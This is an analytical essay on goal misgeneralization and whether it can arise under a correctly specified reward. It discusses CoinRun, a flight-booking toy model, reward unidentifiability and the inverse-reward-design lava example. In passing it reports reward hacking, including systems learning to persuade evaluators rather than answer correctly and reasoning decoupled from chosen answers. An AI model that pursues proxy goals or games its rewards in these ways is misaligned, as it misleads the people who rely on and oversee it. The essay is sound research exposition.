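# Whether goal misgeneralization can occur under a correctly specified training reward

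## The claim and the example it rests on

Goal misgeneralization is a machine learning failure in which a trained system meets a situation that differs from its training and still uses its learned skills competently, but to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. AI safety researchers settled on this name around 2022, although some had discussed the idea for several years before, and the best-known demonstrations use software agents that play simple video games. These researchers distinguish goal misgeneralization from an older problem, in which designers write a bad scoring rule and the system exploits the flaw. They say it can happen even when the scoring rule is correct. Whether they are right depends on what "correct" means for a rule that is applied only to the situations that come up in training.

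### Reward functions and delivered rewards

Most of these scoring rules come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system improves by trial and error. An *agent* acts in an *environment*, for instance a game. At each step the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, picks what to do next; in the experiments that matter here the policy is a neural network. A *reward function* assigns a number to what the agent does. Play proceeds in *episodes*, each of which runs from a starting position until the agent succeeds, dies or runs out of time, and after each batch of play the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the quantity that the policy should maximize as

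$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state of the environment and the agent's action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over everything that could happen when the agent starts in state $s_0$ and follows its policy to the last step $T$. So $R$ enters the sum only at states and actions that the agent has some chance of reaching.

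An agent's *training distribution* consists of the situations it meets while it learns and how often it meets them. Its *deployment distribution* consists of the situations it meets afterwards, in use or in a test. Training has good *coverage* if it includes most of the states that can occur in deployment.

The question about goal misgeneralization depends largely on the difference between a reward function and the rewards an agent receives, which are easy to confuse. If a programmer writes the reward function as code (a *programmatic reward*), anyone can run that code on any state of the environment, including states no agent has reached, and get a number. Other reward functions have no such explicit rule. Developers can train a second neural network to predict how a person would rate a piece of behaviour, or have people give the ratings themselves. In every case, the agent receives a finite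 list of numbers during training for the things it actually did, called the *delivered rewards*.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, describes the training data of many reinforcement-learning algorithms as a set of records that each contain a state, an action, the reward for that action and the next state. The algorithm uses these records, not the reward function's code, so it cannot determine what the code would return for a state that is not in them.

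### The coin experiment

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates a wide variety of levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a fixed series of moves. The reward is 10 points for reaching the coin and zero for everything else. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right of the level, next to the end wall.

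Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these standard levels for 200 million time steps. The agent learned to play well. They then tested it on new levels with one change of substance, which was to put the coin in a random place that the agent could still get to. The agent went on dodging enemies and clearing obstacles as before, but it generally took no notice of the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Sometimes it bumped into the coin on the way. Koch and colleagues concluded that it had learned to reach the far right end, a goal that had earned full marks on every training level and now earned very little. (The group presented a revised version of the paper in 2022 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is this later version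 that uses the term "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed to them; the 2021 version has "objective robustness failure".)

An obvious worry is that the agent was after the coin all along and merely became bad at getting it. Shah and colleagues ran a neat check on this. They repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, averaged the results over ten training runs, and then tested the agents on levels in which the coin was there but invisible. The agents scored almost exactly as much as they did with a visible coin. Whatever points they picked up in the test therefore seem to have come from running into the coin by luck. When an agent misses the coin it gets nothing at all: according to the video page *Goal Misgeneralization*, which accompanies the paper, the episode eventually times out with a reward of zero. (The page labels its main clips as cherry-picked,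 and links to randomly selected ones.)

It is less clear what the agent pursues instead. The network that Koch and colleagues trained has two outputs. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Koch and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there, but the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had learned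 only to move right. "Reach the end of the level" describes both accurately enough in ordinary levels, where the agent cannot move past the wall.

Researchers in this literature can say that an agent has a "goal" without assuming that it has desires. Koch and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict what it does. Shah and colleagues likewise require only that the behaviour be consistent with pursuing the goal, not that the network represent the goal internally. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, they also require that the system still be able to achieve what its designers wanted in the new situation, which rules out cases such as a robot that has forgotten how to jump.

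These are early results with small networks. Each of Koch and colleagues' training runs took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and Shah and colleagues used a type of network that other researchers had built for Atari games. Shah and colleagues also say that they deliberately designed many of their examples to display the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would happen otherwise. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later covered agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments outside its training distribution. It treats goal generalization as a problem of predicting what an agent will do in a new environment from how it was trained. The coin is still the standard illustration, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain goal misgeneralization to policymakers.

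### Bad rewards and ambiguous rewards

The *intended goal* in CoinRun is to get the coin. "Get to the end of the level" is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that earns about as much reward as the intended one in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a proxy goal slightly more formally, as a reward function under which the best behaviour resembles the best behaviour under the true goal in most training situations but differs radically in some new ones. A level with the coin halfway along is a *distinguishing situation*, because the two goals require different actions there. The original training levels contained no such situation. Training on even a few levels with the coin elsewhere makes the failure much rarer.

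In *reward misspecification*, by contrast, the reward function itself scores unwanted behaviour highly, so an agent can behave badly and still earn a high reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an experiment in which human feedback rewarded persuasive answers, and AI systems became better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right but no better at getting them right. Researchers call exploiting this kind of fault specification gaming or reward hacking. At least in principle, designers can fix the fault by finding the behaviour that scores too highly and changing its score.

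Shah and colleagues diagnose *underspecification* in their own examples. None of the training data is wrong, but the data fit several goals equally well. Which goal the system ends up with must therefore depend on the *inductive bias* of the model and its training algorithm, which is their tendency to arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit. Chance also plays a part, for example through the random numbers with which training starts. Koch and colleagues agree that CoinRun is underspecified in this way. In their training levels the coin was always in the same place, so the rewards were consistent with either the coin or that place being the goal.

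Shah and colleagues also say that misspecification leads to failures of *outer alignment*, where the training objective does not match what the designers want, and that underspecification leads to failures of *inner alignment*, where the goal shown in the system's behaviour does not match the training objective. Because other authors define these alignment terms differently, and some reserve "inner alignment" for systems that explicitly search for ways to meet an objective of their own, "misspecification" and "underspecification" are safer terms to use.

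### How researchers state the claim

The idea that a system could end up with the wrong objective even though its designers supplied the right one predates the experiments. Koch and colleagues trace it to informal discussions from 2016 and above all to *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which was the main inspiration for their work. In the 2022 version of their paper, they write that goal misgeneralization differs from reward misspecification because it "may lead to failure even if the reward function is perfectly specified". They add in a footnote that a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained with, unlike one that exploits a faulty reward.

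Shah and colleagues state the claim in their subtitle, *Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. In the abstract, they write that a system may pursue an undesired goal not only when its specification is flawed but "even when the specification is correct". Shah, Krakovna and colleagues make the same contrast in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), a DeepMind blog post that presented the work to a wider public, though its title refers to "rewards" instead of "specifications".

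By 2025, authors could present the claim as settled. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, states that goal misgeneralization can occur even if designers specify their goal perfectly, and uses CoinRun as the example. It explains that a correctly specified goal in this case means that collecting the coin always earns a reward and nothing else does.

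These formulations are not quite interchangeable. Koch and colleagues apply "perfectly specified" to the reward function, which also covers states that never arise in training. Shah and colleagues refer to correct specifications in their title, but in the body of the paper they define the failure as one that occurs "despite receiving correct feedback during training", which concerns only the rewards delivered. They apply the same standard to individual cases. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following a partner that knew the order, and it kept following when the researchers swapped in a partner that got the order wrong. Shah and colleagues deny that there was any misspecification, because the agent had only ever received rewards for visiting the spheres in the correct order. That shows the rewards were correct in training, but finding out whether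 the reward function was correct everywhere else would require examining the function itself. The gap is easy to overlook in CoinRun because one short rule produced all the training rewards and also determines what the agent should get anywhere else.

There are at least five things that someone could mean by calling a training reward correct:

- It is right on the training data: every reward that the agent actually received was the one its designers would have wanted it to receive.
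- It is right on every possible state: the reward function gives the right number wherever anyone might run it, including in situations that training never produced.
- It is right about the agent's reasons: it rewards the agent for doing the right thing because of the intended goal, and withholds the reward when some other goal led to the same action.
- It is right together with the training environment: the reward function and the situations in which the agent learns jointly single out the intended goal.
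- It is right in its effect on the learner: a system that trains on it does in fact come to pursue the intended goal.

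## Why correct rewards can leave the goal undetermined

The usual argument that goal misgeneralization can happen under a correct reward asks very little of the word "correct". It needs only that every reward the agent actually received was the right one. It runs as follows:

Premise 1: Two different goals can call for the same actions in every situation that the agent meets in training.

Premise 2: Training shapes the agent's policy only through the rewards delivered in those situations.

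If two goals earn the same correct rewards throughout training, those rewards cannot favour one goal over the other, so inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent pursues.

Premise 4: Nothing guarantees that inductive bias and chance will favour the intended goal.

Conclusion: An agent can receive nothing but correct rewards and still learn to pursue a goal that its designers did not intend.

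Premise 3 is an intermediate step, meant to follow from premises 1 and 2. Shah and colleagues express the core of the argument in terms of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. With parameters $\theta$, the network computes a policy $f_\theta$. If two settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ both score well on the training data, but $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$ act differently in the test, training may end at either setting.

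### Booking flights for Alice

Shah and colleagues also give a small example with no neural network in it, so a reader can check every step by hand. An AI assistant has to book flights for a user called Alice, and it learns what she likes from two of her past bookings. It describes each flight by three numbers, which are its cost, its number of stops, and a 1 if it involves flying at night or a 0 if it does not. Three weights turn these numbers into a score:

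$$\text{score} = \theta_{\text{cost}} \cdot \text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}} \cdot \text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}} \cdot \text{night}$$

The assistant books the highest-scoring flight from a list. It learns by searching for weights that reproduce Alice's choices. Her true weights are $[-1, -5, -3]$, so she prefers cheaper flights, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes flying at night. The assistant happens to find $[1, -5, 2]$, which would mean she dislikes stops just as much but enjoys paying more and flying at night.

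The flight that Alice chose from the first list costs 7, has no stops and leaves at night. Its score is $-7 - 0 - 3 = -10$ under her own weights and $7 - 0 + 2 = 9$ under the learned weights. The table gives the remaining scores. The two training lists come from Shah and colleagues, and the test list is invented, with easy numbers.

| List | Cost, stops, night | Score under Alice's weights | Score under the learned weights |
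|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 7, 0, 1 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| Training 1 | 4, 1, 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Training 1 | 8, 1, 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Training 2 | 8, 0, 1 (Alice's choice) | −11 | 10 |
| Training 2 | 5, 1, 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Training 2 | 7, 1, 0 | −12 | 2 |
| Test | 3, 0, 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Test | 6, 0, 0 | −6 | 6 |
| Test | 9, 0, 1 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights pick Alice's flight from both training lists, so the assistant makes no mistakes in training. On the test list, Alice would take the cheap daytime flight, but the assistant books the expensive night flight, which is the worst of the three for her. In Shah and colleagues' own test, it also books the flight she would like least. The assistant is able to book the flight Alice wants, since that would only require different values for its three weights.

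Each training list contains a single non-stop flight, and Alice takes it. A strong dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices, whatever she thinks about money or sleep. Every flight on the test list is non-stop, so this dislike makes no difference there, and the booking depends entirely on her preferences about money and sleep, which the training data did not reveal.

Alice's choices impose four inequalities on the weights, which reduce to two: $\theta_{\text{stops}} \le 3\theta_{\text{cost}}$ and $\theta_{\text{stops}} \le \theta_{\text{night}} - |\theta_{\text{cost}}|$. Any weights for cost and night flights satisfy these if the weight for stops is negative enough. Shah and colleagues remark that a large fraction of possible weights fit. If one draws each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, about 17% of the draws fit, and roughly four in five of those have a *positive* weight for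 cost, because Alice passed over a cheaper flight both times. An assistant that picked at random among the fitting weights would therefore usually conclude that she likes spending money. An assistant that assumed people prefer to pay less could not reach that conclusion from the same two bookings. The two assistants differ in inductive bias, which Alice's choices do not affect.

### Unidentifiable rewards and underspecified training

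Researchers had already met this difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where the task is to infer an agent's unknown reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not reveal the reward function.

*Representational unidentifiability* comes from the way people write rewards down. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. Weights of $[-2, -10, -6]$ describe Alice exactly as well as $[-1, -5, -3]$ do. Amin and Singh also include the trivial reward function, which gives every state the same reward and so makes all behaviour equally good. It is therefore consistent with anything an agent does. No amount of observation removes this ambiguity, but it is mostly harmless,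 because reward functions that agree on the best behaviour everywhere are hardly different goals.

*Experimental unidentifiability* is the kind that matters for premise 1. It occurs when two reward functions would lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer has seen, but to different behaviour in some other environment. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a grid of squares with walls, which always takes the shortest route to a square marked x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, is also worth a little and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest route to x. The observer can find out by moving the walls. One new layout shows that y is rewarding, and another shows that the agent will settle for y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four.

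More environments can remove experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can rearrange the environment in any way needs very few arrangements, because the number grows only with $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the error the observer will tolerate. They concede that nobody has quite that much control. In a more realistic simulation, the observer could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. With rewards between 0 and 10, the best estimate from any single layout was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

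Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) apply this distinction to trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the revised version of the coin paper. They argue that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability if no situation that distinguishes the possible goals appears until testing. The parallel is inexact because a reinforcement-learning agent is given its rewards and does not have to infer them from anyone's behaviour. It fits the designers better, since they see the agent do everything right in training but cannot tell from this which goal it is pursuing. The training algorithm is hardly better placed to distinguish these goals, because two policies that act the same way receive the same rewards.

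Langosco and colleagues also draw on research on underspecification in machine learning, particularly *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong answer. For example, one system for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew that the photographs don't show, so the best possible predictor on those photographs has to use them. In an underspecified problem, a good predictor exists that would also do well in deployment, but the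 training procedure cannot distinguish it from the others.

D'Amour and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by training the same systems repeatedly and changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The resulting systems performed equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests designed to probe particular weaknesses. This held in every application they tried, including medical imaging and language processing, and it supports the "chance" part of premise 3. Langosco and colleagues, however, report the same misdirected behaviour in the game-playing agents across multiple random seeds, so inductive bias seems to have mattered much more than chance in that case.

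### When an agent learns a proxy

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization can occur only if two conditions hold. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, or it will act incompetently in a new situation. Second, there must be a proxy goal that differs from the intended goal in the test. They point out that both conditions are weak, since almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. Neither condition guarantees that the agent will learn the proxy, and whether it does depends mostly on inductive bias.

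Langosco and colleagues give reasons to expect that agents will often learn a proxy instead of the intended goal. A proxy may depend on features that are simpler or otherwise easier for the network to learn. It may also be *denser*, meaning the agent has more chances to achieve it. In one of their games, an agent earned reward only for opening chests, but each chest required a key, and the agent learned to gather keys even when it had far more than it could use. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures that care more about food and love.

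Simplicity does not reliably predict which goal an agent will learn, however. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour had more influence than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young used the same training algorithm to train agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but they found that shape usually had more influence than colour.

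Brown and Young's study is nonetheless the best evidence so far that the goal an agent learns follows some pattern. They rewarded each agent for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object as the goal. After training, Brown and Young put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. Training had not required consistent preferences between objects, but the agents mostly had them. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents were still attracted to features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked those features. When the two goals shared a feature, agents became more attracted to it and learned to value the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would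 have.

To predict such preferences, they describe an object by a list of features $\phi$ and suppose that an agent values it at $\phi \cdot S w$. Here $w$ is a short list of numbers that changes in training, and the matrix $S$ records how readily the network learns to value each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. If $w$ starts at zero and the agent trains on a goal object with features $\phi^{(g)}$, the value that it comes to place on some other object $\phi'$ is approximately

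$$\frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi' \cdot S S^{T} \phi^{(g)}}{\lVert S^{T} \phi^{(g)} \rVert^2}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. The goal object itself gets a value of $1/\tau$, and other objects get more or less of this according to how similar to the goal the network, in effect, takes them to be. A single set of 57 fitted numbers gave good predictions for all 298 agents in the study. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. These are small networks of one design in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent, so it would be rash to carry the numbers over to anything else. But they do show that "inductive bias decides" need not mean "anyone's guess".

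No general explanation of why one goal is easier to learn than another has been tested comparably well. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, conjectures that a simpler goal constrains fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to arrive at one of them. The post leaves this untested for lack of time. A commenter suggested that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. Early goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents, which fits that suggestion quite well.

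### How much the argument establishes

Shah and colleagues say that their account of goal misgeneralization shows only that training can produce either the intended goal or another one, and does not predict which. They add that inductive bias will typically make one outcome much more likely than the other, and they call for research on how often the more likely outcome is the wrong one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, and proves a general result about goals. In the paper, a training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$ if the two have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training. Suppose the environment is ambiguous in this way and, in some new situation, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ does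 very badly by $U$. Then a training method that might return *any* agent that is optimal in training might return one that pursues $\tilde{U}$ outside training. In one of the paper's examples, a system learns to judge computer code from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

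The proof depends on the assumption that the training method does not favor one agent over another with an equally good record. Someone who doubts that goal misgeneralization is a serious risk will doubt this assumption. The theorem would not apply to a method with a strong enough bias towards the intended goal.

Another objection to Premise 1 is that exact ties must be rare. Over millions of steps of varied training, the intended goal and the proxy will surely sometimes require different actions, and the rewards will then favour the intended goal. This is true, but the argument does not need exact ties. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of training situations are distinguishing situations, and that an agent with the proxy goal loses reward $L$ in each of them. Its average reward is then only $pL$ below the best possible. If the coin were away from the end in one level out of a thousand, an agent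 that always missed it there would lose 10 points in that level but only 0.01 points on average, and training might well stop before correcting the fault. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* formalizes this point by proving that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when training approximately minimizes the expected shortfall in whichever situations make it largest, since a rare failure then counts at its full size $L$. In the paper's grid-world experiments, existing methods of the second kind were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

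Near-ties weaken premise 3 because the rewards then give some evidence about which goal is right. We can say only that they favour the intended goal too weakly to outweigh a bias in the other direction. A policy with the wrong goal can also score well when the two goals predict different rewards. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, the training rewards contained all the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but the agent still learned to collect more shields than it needed.

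Pretraining raises the most serious doubt about the argument. Premise 2 fits an agent whose network starts with random parameters and so learns everything about its task from the rewards. Developers of current language models usually begin reinforcement learning with a network that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. That writing presumably includes many more travellers who want cheap flights than travellers who want expensive ones. If two goals fit the rewards equally well and one of them is what people usually mean, pretraining may make the network adopt that goal. Shah and colleagues themselves mention pretraining among the techniques that can make systems more robust.

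Whether it does settle the matter is an empirical question, and the answer could differ across models and tasks. Some evidence suggests that it does not always do so. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a language model on multiple-choice questions with a reward that was correct but confounded with the position of the right answer. Every training example was factually and logically sound, yet training decoupled the model's reasoning from the option it selected. And if early goals persist in larger systems as they did in Brown and Young's mazes, earlier training could just as well entrench an unintended goal as an intended one. Premise 4 still holds because a helpful tendency is not a guarantee, though the conclusion is less worrying the more reliable that tendency turns out to be.

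Some researchers try to avoid leaving the choice to inductive bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a system could keep track of all the policies that fit its training data and defer to a human whenever they disagree. They note that a system that acts only when all the policies agree may be too cautious to be useful, and that one that takes a weighted average depends heavily on its initial weights.

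*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of this on the coin game. The agent trained on the standard levels, then gathered images from 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no rewards. From these, an algorithm produced two hypotheses about the reward function, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A human could then choose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary agent and 55.5% for a policy of always moving right. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without human input, got it in 65.4%. Aligned AI, the company that owns the algorithm, has not made it public, so other researchers cannot easily check how it arrived at those two hypotheses when many others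 would have fitted the rewards. The images of misplaced coins and the human's choice, which amounted to one bit, added information that further training on the standard levels would not have supplied.

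## A reward that is only evaluated on training states

The weakest of the five senses of "correct" concerns only the delivered rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, restates the claim about goal misgeneralization in much this sense, with a reward specified "correctly" in the training setting. (The quotation marks around "correctly" are in the original.)

CoinRun's reward easily counts as correct in this weak sense. This sense is appealing mainly because anyone with the training records can check the rewards one by one, without asking what the reward would have been in other situations.

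The weak sense of correctness is also very lenient. Suppose CoinRun had a bug that gave 1,000 points for jumping into a certain corner, and the agent never happened to jump there during training. Every reward it received would be right, so the reward function would count as correct. If another agent trained with a different random seed found the corner during training, the same code would count as incorrect. Whether a reward function is correct in this sense can therefore change from one training run to the next. Yet a bug like this is what most people mean by reward misspecification, which is supposed to be a different problem from goal misgeneralization. To distinguish the two problems, researchers need a test that goes beyond the training records.

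### Scoring the behaviour with the original reward

The usual test is to run the training reward function on what the agent did in the new situation and see whether the total is high or low. It comes from the footnote in which Langosco and colleagues contrast a misgeneralizing agent, which scores poorly on its training reward, with one that exploits a faulty reward.

Their formal definition contains the same condition. It compares the probability of the agent's path through the test environment if the agent were trying to maximize some reward function with its probability if the agent were a "device", which follows a rule without pursuing anything. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if the first probability is higher on average and the test reward is low. Langosco and colleagues computed these quantities for several policies in a small grid world. One policy found the goal square wherever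 it was, and another went to where the goal square had been in training. Both came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, whereas a policy that got stuck when its starting position changed came out at about 0.07. So the comparison of probabilities identifies competent behaviour, but only the test reward separates the good policy from the misgeneralizing one.

Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, builds a whole classification on the test. He considers a policy that earns high reward in training and then moves to a different environment without retraining. If it behaves incompetently there, its capabilities have failed to generalize. If it behaves competently and as people want, it is aligned. If it behaves competently but undesirably, the diagnosis depends on the original reward function: a high score means reward misspecification and a low score means goal misgeneralization.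 (Ngo puts reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward, into a separate category.)

Ngo notes that this requires someone to evaluate the original reward function in the new environment. He thinks this makes sense if the environments are fairly similar, as when a program that learned Go against AI opponents plays a human, or if the reward function is fairly general. But the failures that worry him most involve policies that remain competent in environments very unlike the ones they trained in. There may then be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, which makes the two failures harder to distinguish. In an earlier discussion under the forum post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, he had written that bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward function "or a natural generalisation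 of it" would have rewarded it highly. Applying that definition requires somebody to decide which generalization is the natural one.

A member of Langosco's group has conceded online that extending a reward function beyond the training distribution is "generally sketchy", but added that no alternative definition seemed less flawed.

### Two rewards that produce the same agent

The test requires reward values that training never used, and the derivation below shows exactly how much depends on them. The derivation does not come from any of the works discussed so far, and its test numbers are invented.

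Two teams each train an agent on the standard CoinRun levels, and both want it to get the coin. The coin team's reward function, $R_{\text{coin}}$, gives 10 points when the agent touches the coin. The wall team's, $R_{\text{wall}}$, gives 10 points when the agent reaches the right-hand wall, which is next to the coin in the training levels. If, as a slight idealization, the agent always reaches both in the same step and the episode ends there, the two functions agree on every training episode, including those in which the agent dies and gets no reward.

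Let $\theta_k$ be the network's parameters after $k$ rounds of training, $D_k$ the records of states, actions and rewards from the next round of play, and $\omega$ all the random numbers that training uses. The training algorithm is some rule $U$ that computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = U(\theta_k, D_k, \omega).$$

If both teams start with the same parameters $\theta_0$ and use the same random numbers $\omega$, their agents make the same moves in the same levels in the first round. The two reward functions assign the same rewards to those moves, so both teams collect the same $D_0$ and compute the same $\theta_1$. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the teams finish with identical networks. If they used different random numbers, their agents might differ, but each team would have the same chance of ending up with any given agent.

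Suppose we test this network on 100 levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The levels continue after the agent touches the coin, so that both functions can score the same episodes, and each function gives a reward at most once per level. The agent reaches the wall in 90 levels and touches the coin by accident in 30.

| | Coin team | Wall team |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers wanted | The coin | The coin |
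| Delivered rewards in training | Identical | Identical |
| Trained policy | Identical | Identical |
| Test score, out of 1,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Diagnosis | Goal misgeneralization | Reward misspecification |

The same agent would be diagnosed with a misgeneralized goal or a misspecified reward depending on which team trained it. If the wall team replaced its reward function with $R_{\text{coin}}$ after training, then even though the agent stayed the same, the diagnosis would change from a misspecified reward to a misgeneralized goal.

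Nor is there any need to stop at two functions. For any number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the blend $\lambda R_{\text{coin}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{wall}}$ also pays exactly 10 points at the end of a successful training level, so it also produces the same agent. Its test score is

$$300\lambda + 900(1-\lambda) = 900 - 600\lambda,$$

which can be anything from 300 to 900. With $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the agent scores 600 out of 1,000, and it is unclear whether that is high or low. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the test reward be "low", and Ngo gives no threshold either.

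The distinction is still meaningful, because the coin team and the wall team wrote different code and the wall team made a mistake. But watching the agent or studying its network could not reveal which team trained it. That requires reading the reward function. Outsiders who see a commercial AI system misbehave usually cannot do that, so they cannot apply the test.

A commenter on *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* draws a different lesson from a similar pair of rewards. An agent has to find the exit of a maze, and every exit door in the training mazes is red. The commenter calls a reward for reaching red objects an outer alignment failure, because it would not train the right behaviour in mazes with blue exits. The commenter considers a reward for reaching the exit outer aligned, although the agent might still learn to look for red things. The commenter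 adds that with an outer failure, training generally cannot produce an aligned model, whereas with an inner failure, an aligned model is among the best solutions. That cannot be right for this pair, at least if nothing else in the training mazes is red. The two rewards are then identical throughout training, so a model that looks for exits is among the best solutions for both. The red-object reward would rule out that model only if training included a maze where the two rewards differed.

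One way to avoid giving identical agents different diagnoses is to leave the reward function out of the definition. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization as behaviour in a new distribution that competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one. Both teams intended the agent to get the coin, so both agents count. The drawback is that the term now also covers the wall team's failure, in which the reward function was wrong. Goal misgeneralization can still happen with a correctly written reward, as the coin team's agent shows, but it no longer excludes reward misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explicitly allows for a system with both problems, because its designers specified the goal imperfectly and the system then generalized badly.

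Shah and colleagues use the weak sense in their informal description, but their formal definition takes the intended goal from the scoring function, which evaluates the system in training. The wall team's scoring function makes reaching the wall the intended goal, and the agent reaches the wall in the test. On a strict reading, the agent therefore does not have a misgeneralized goal, even though every reward it received was correct and it ignores the coin its designers wanted it to get.

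### A reward for walking into lava

The best-known example of a reward with a harmful gap predates the coin experiment. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer called Alice who wants a robot called Rob to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She expects Rob to meet only these kinds of terrain and writes a reward function accordingly. After deployment, Rob comes across lava. In the simplest version, the total reward for a route is a weighted sum,

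$$w_{\text{target}}\, n_{\text{target}} + w_{\text{dirt}}\, n_{\text{dirt}} + w_{\text{grass}}\, n_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{lava}}\, n_{\text{lava}},$$

where each $n$ counts the squares of one kind along the route. In the experiments, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the target, while the test maps were 5% lava. Since $n_{\text{lava}}$ was always zero in training, $w_{\text{lava}}$ could have had any value without making a difference. Alice's function did not penalize lava, so when a direct route led across it, Rob took that route.

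Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a misspecified reward, and Langosco and colleagues cite it as an example of misspecification that can look like goal misgeneralization. In the weak sense, though, Alice's reward was correct, because it led to the behaviour she wanted on every kind of terrain in the training map.

Rohin Shah makes the example more extreme in the same discussion where Ngo wrote of a natural generalization. In his version, the reward function gives +100 for lava. If designers check the reward only on the training distribution, it passes. If they then check whether the robot's behaviour is good according to that reward function, a robot that walks through lava whenever it can also passes, even though the lava destroys it.

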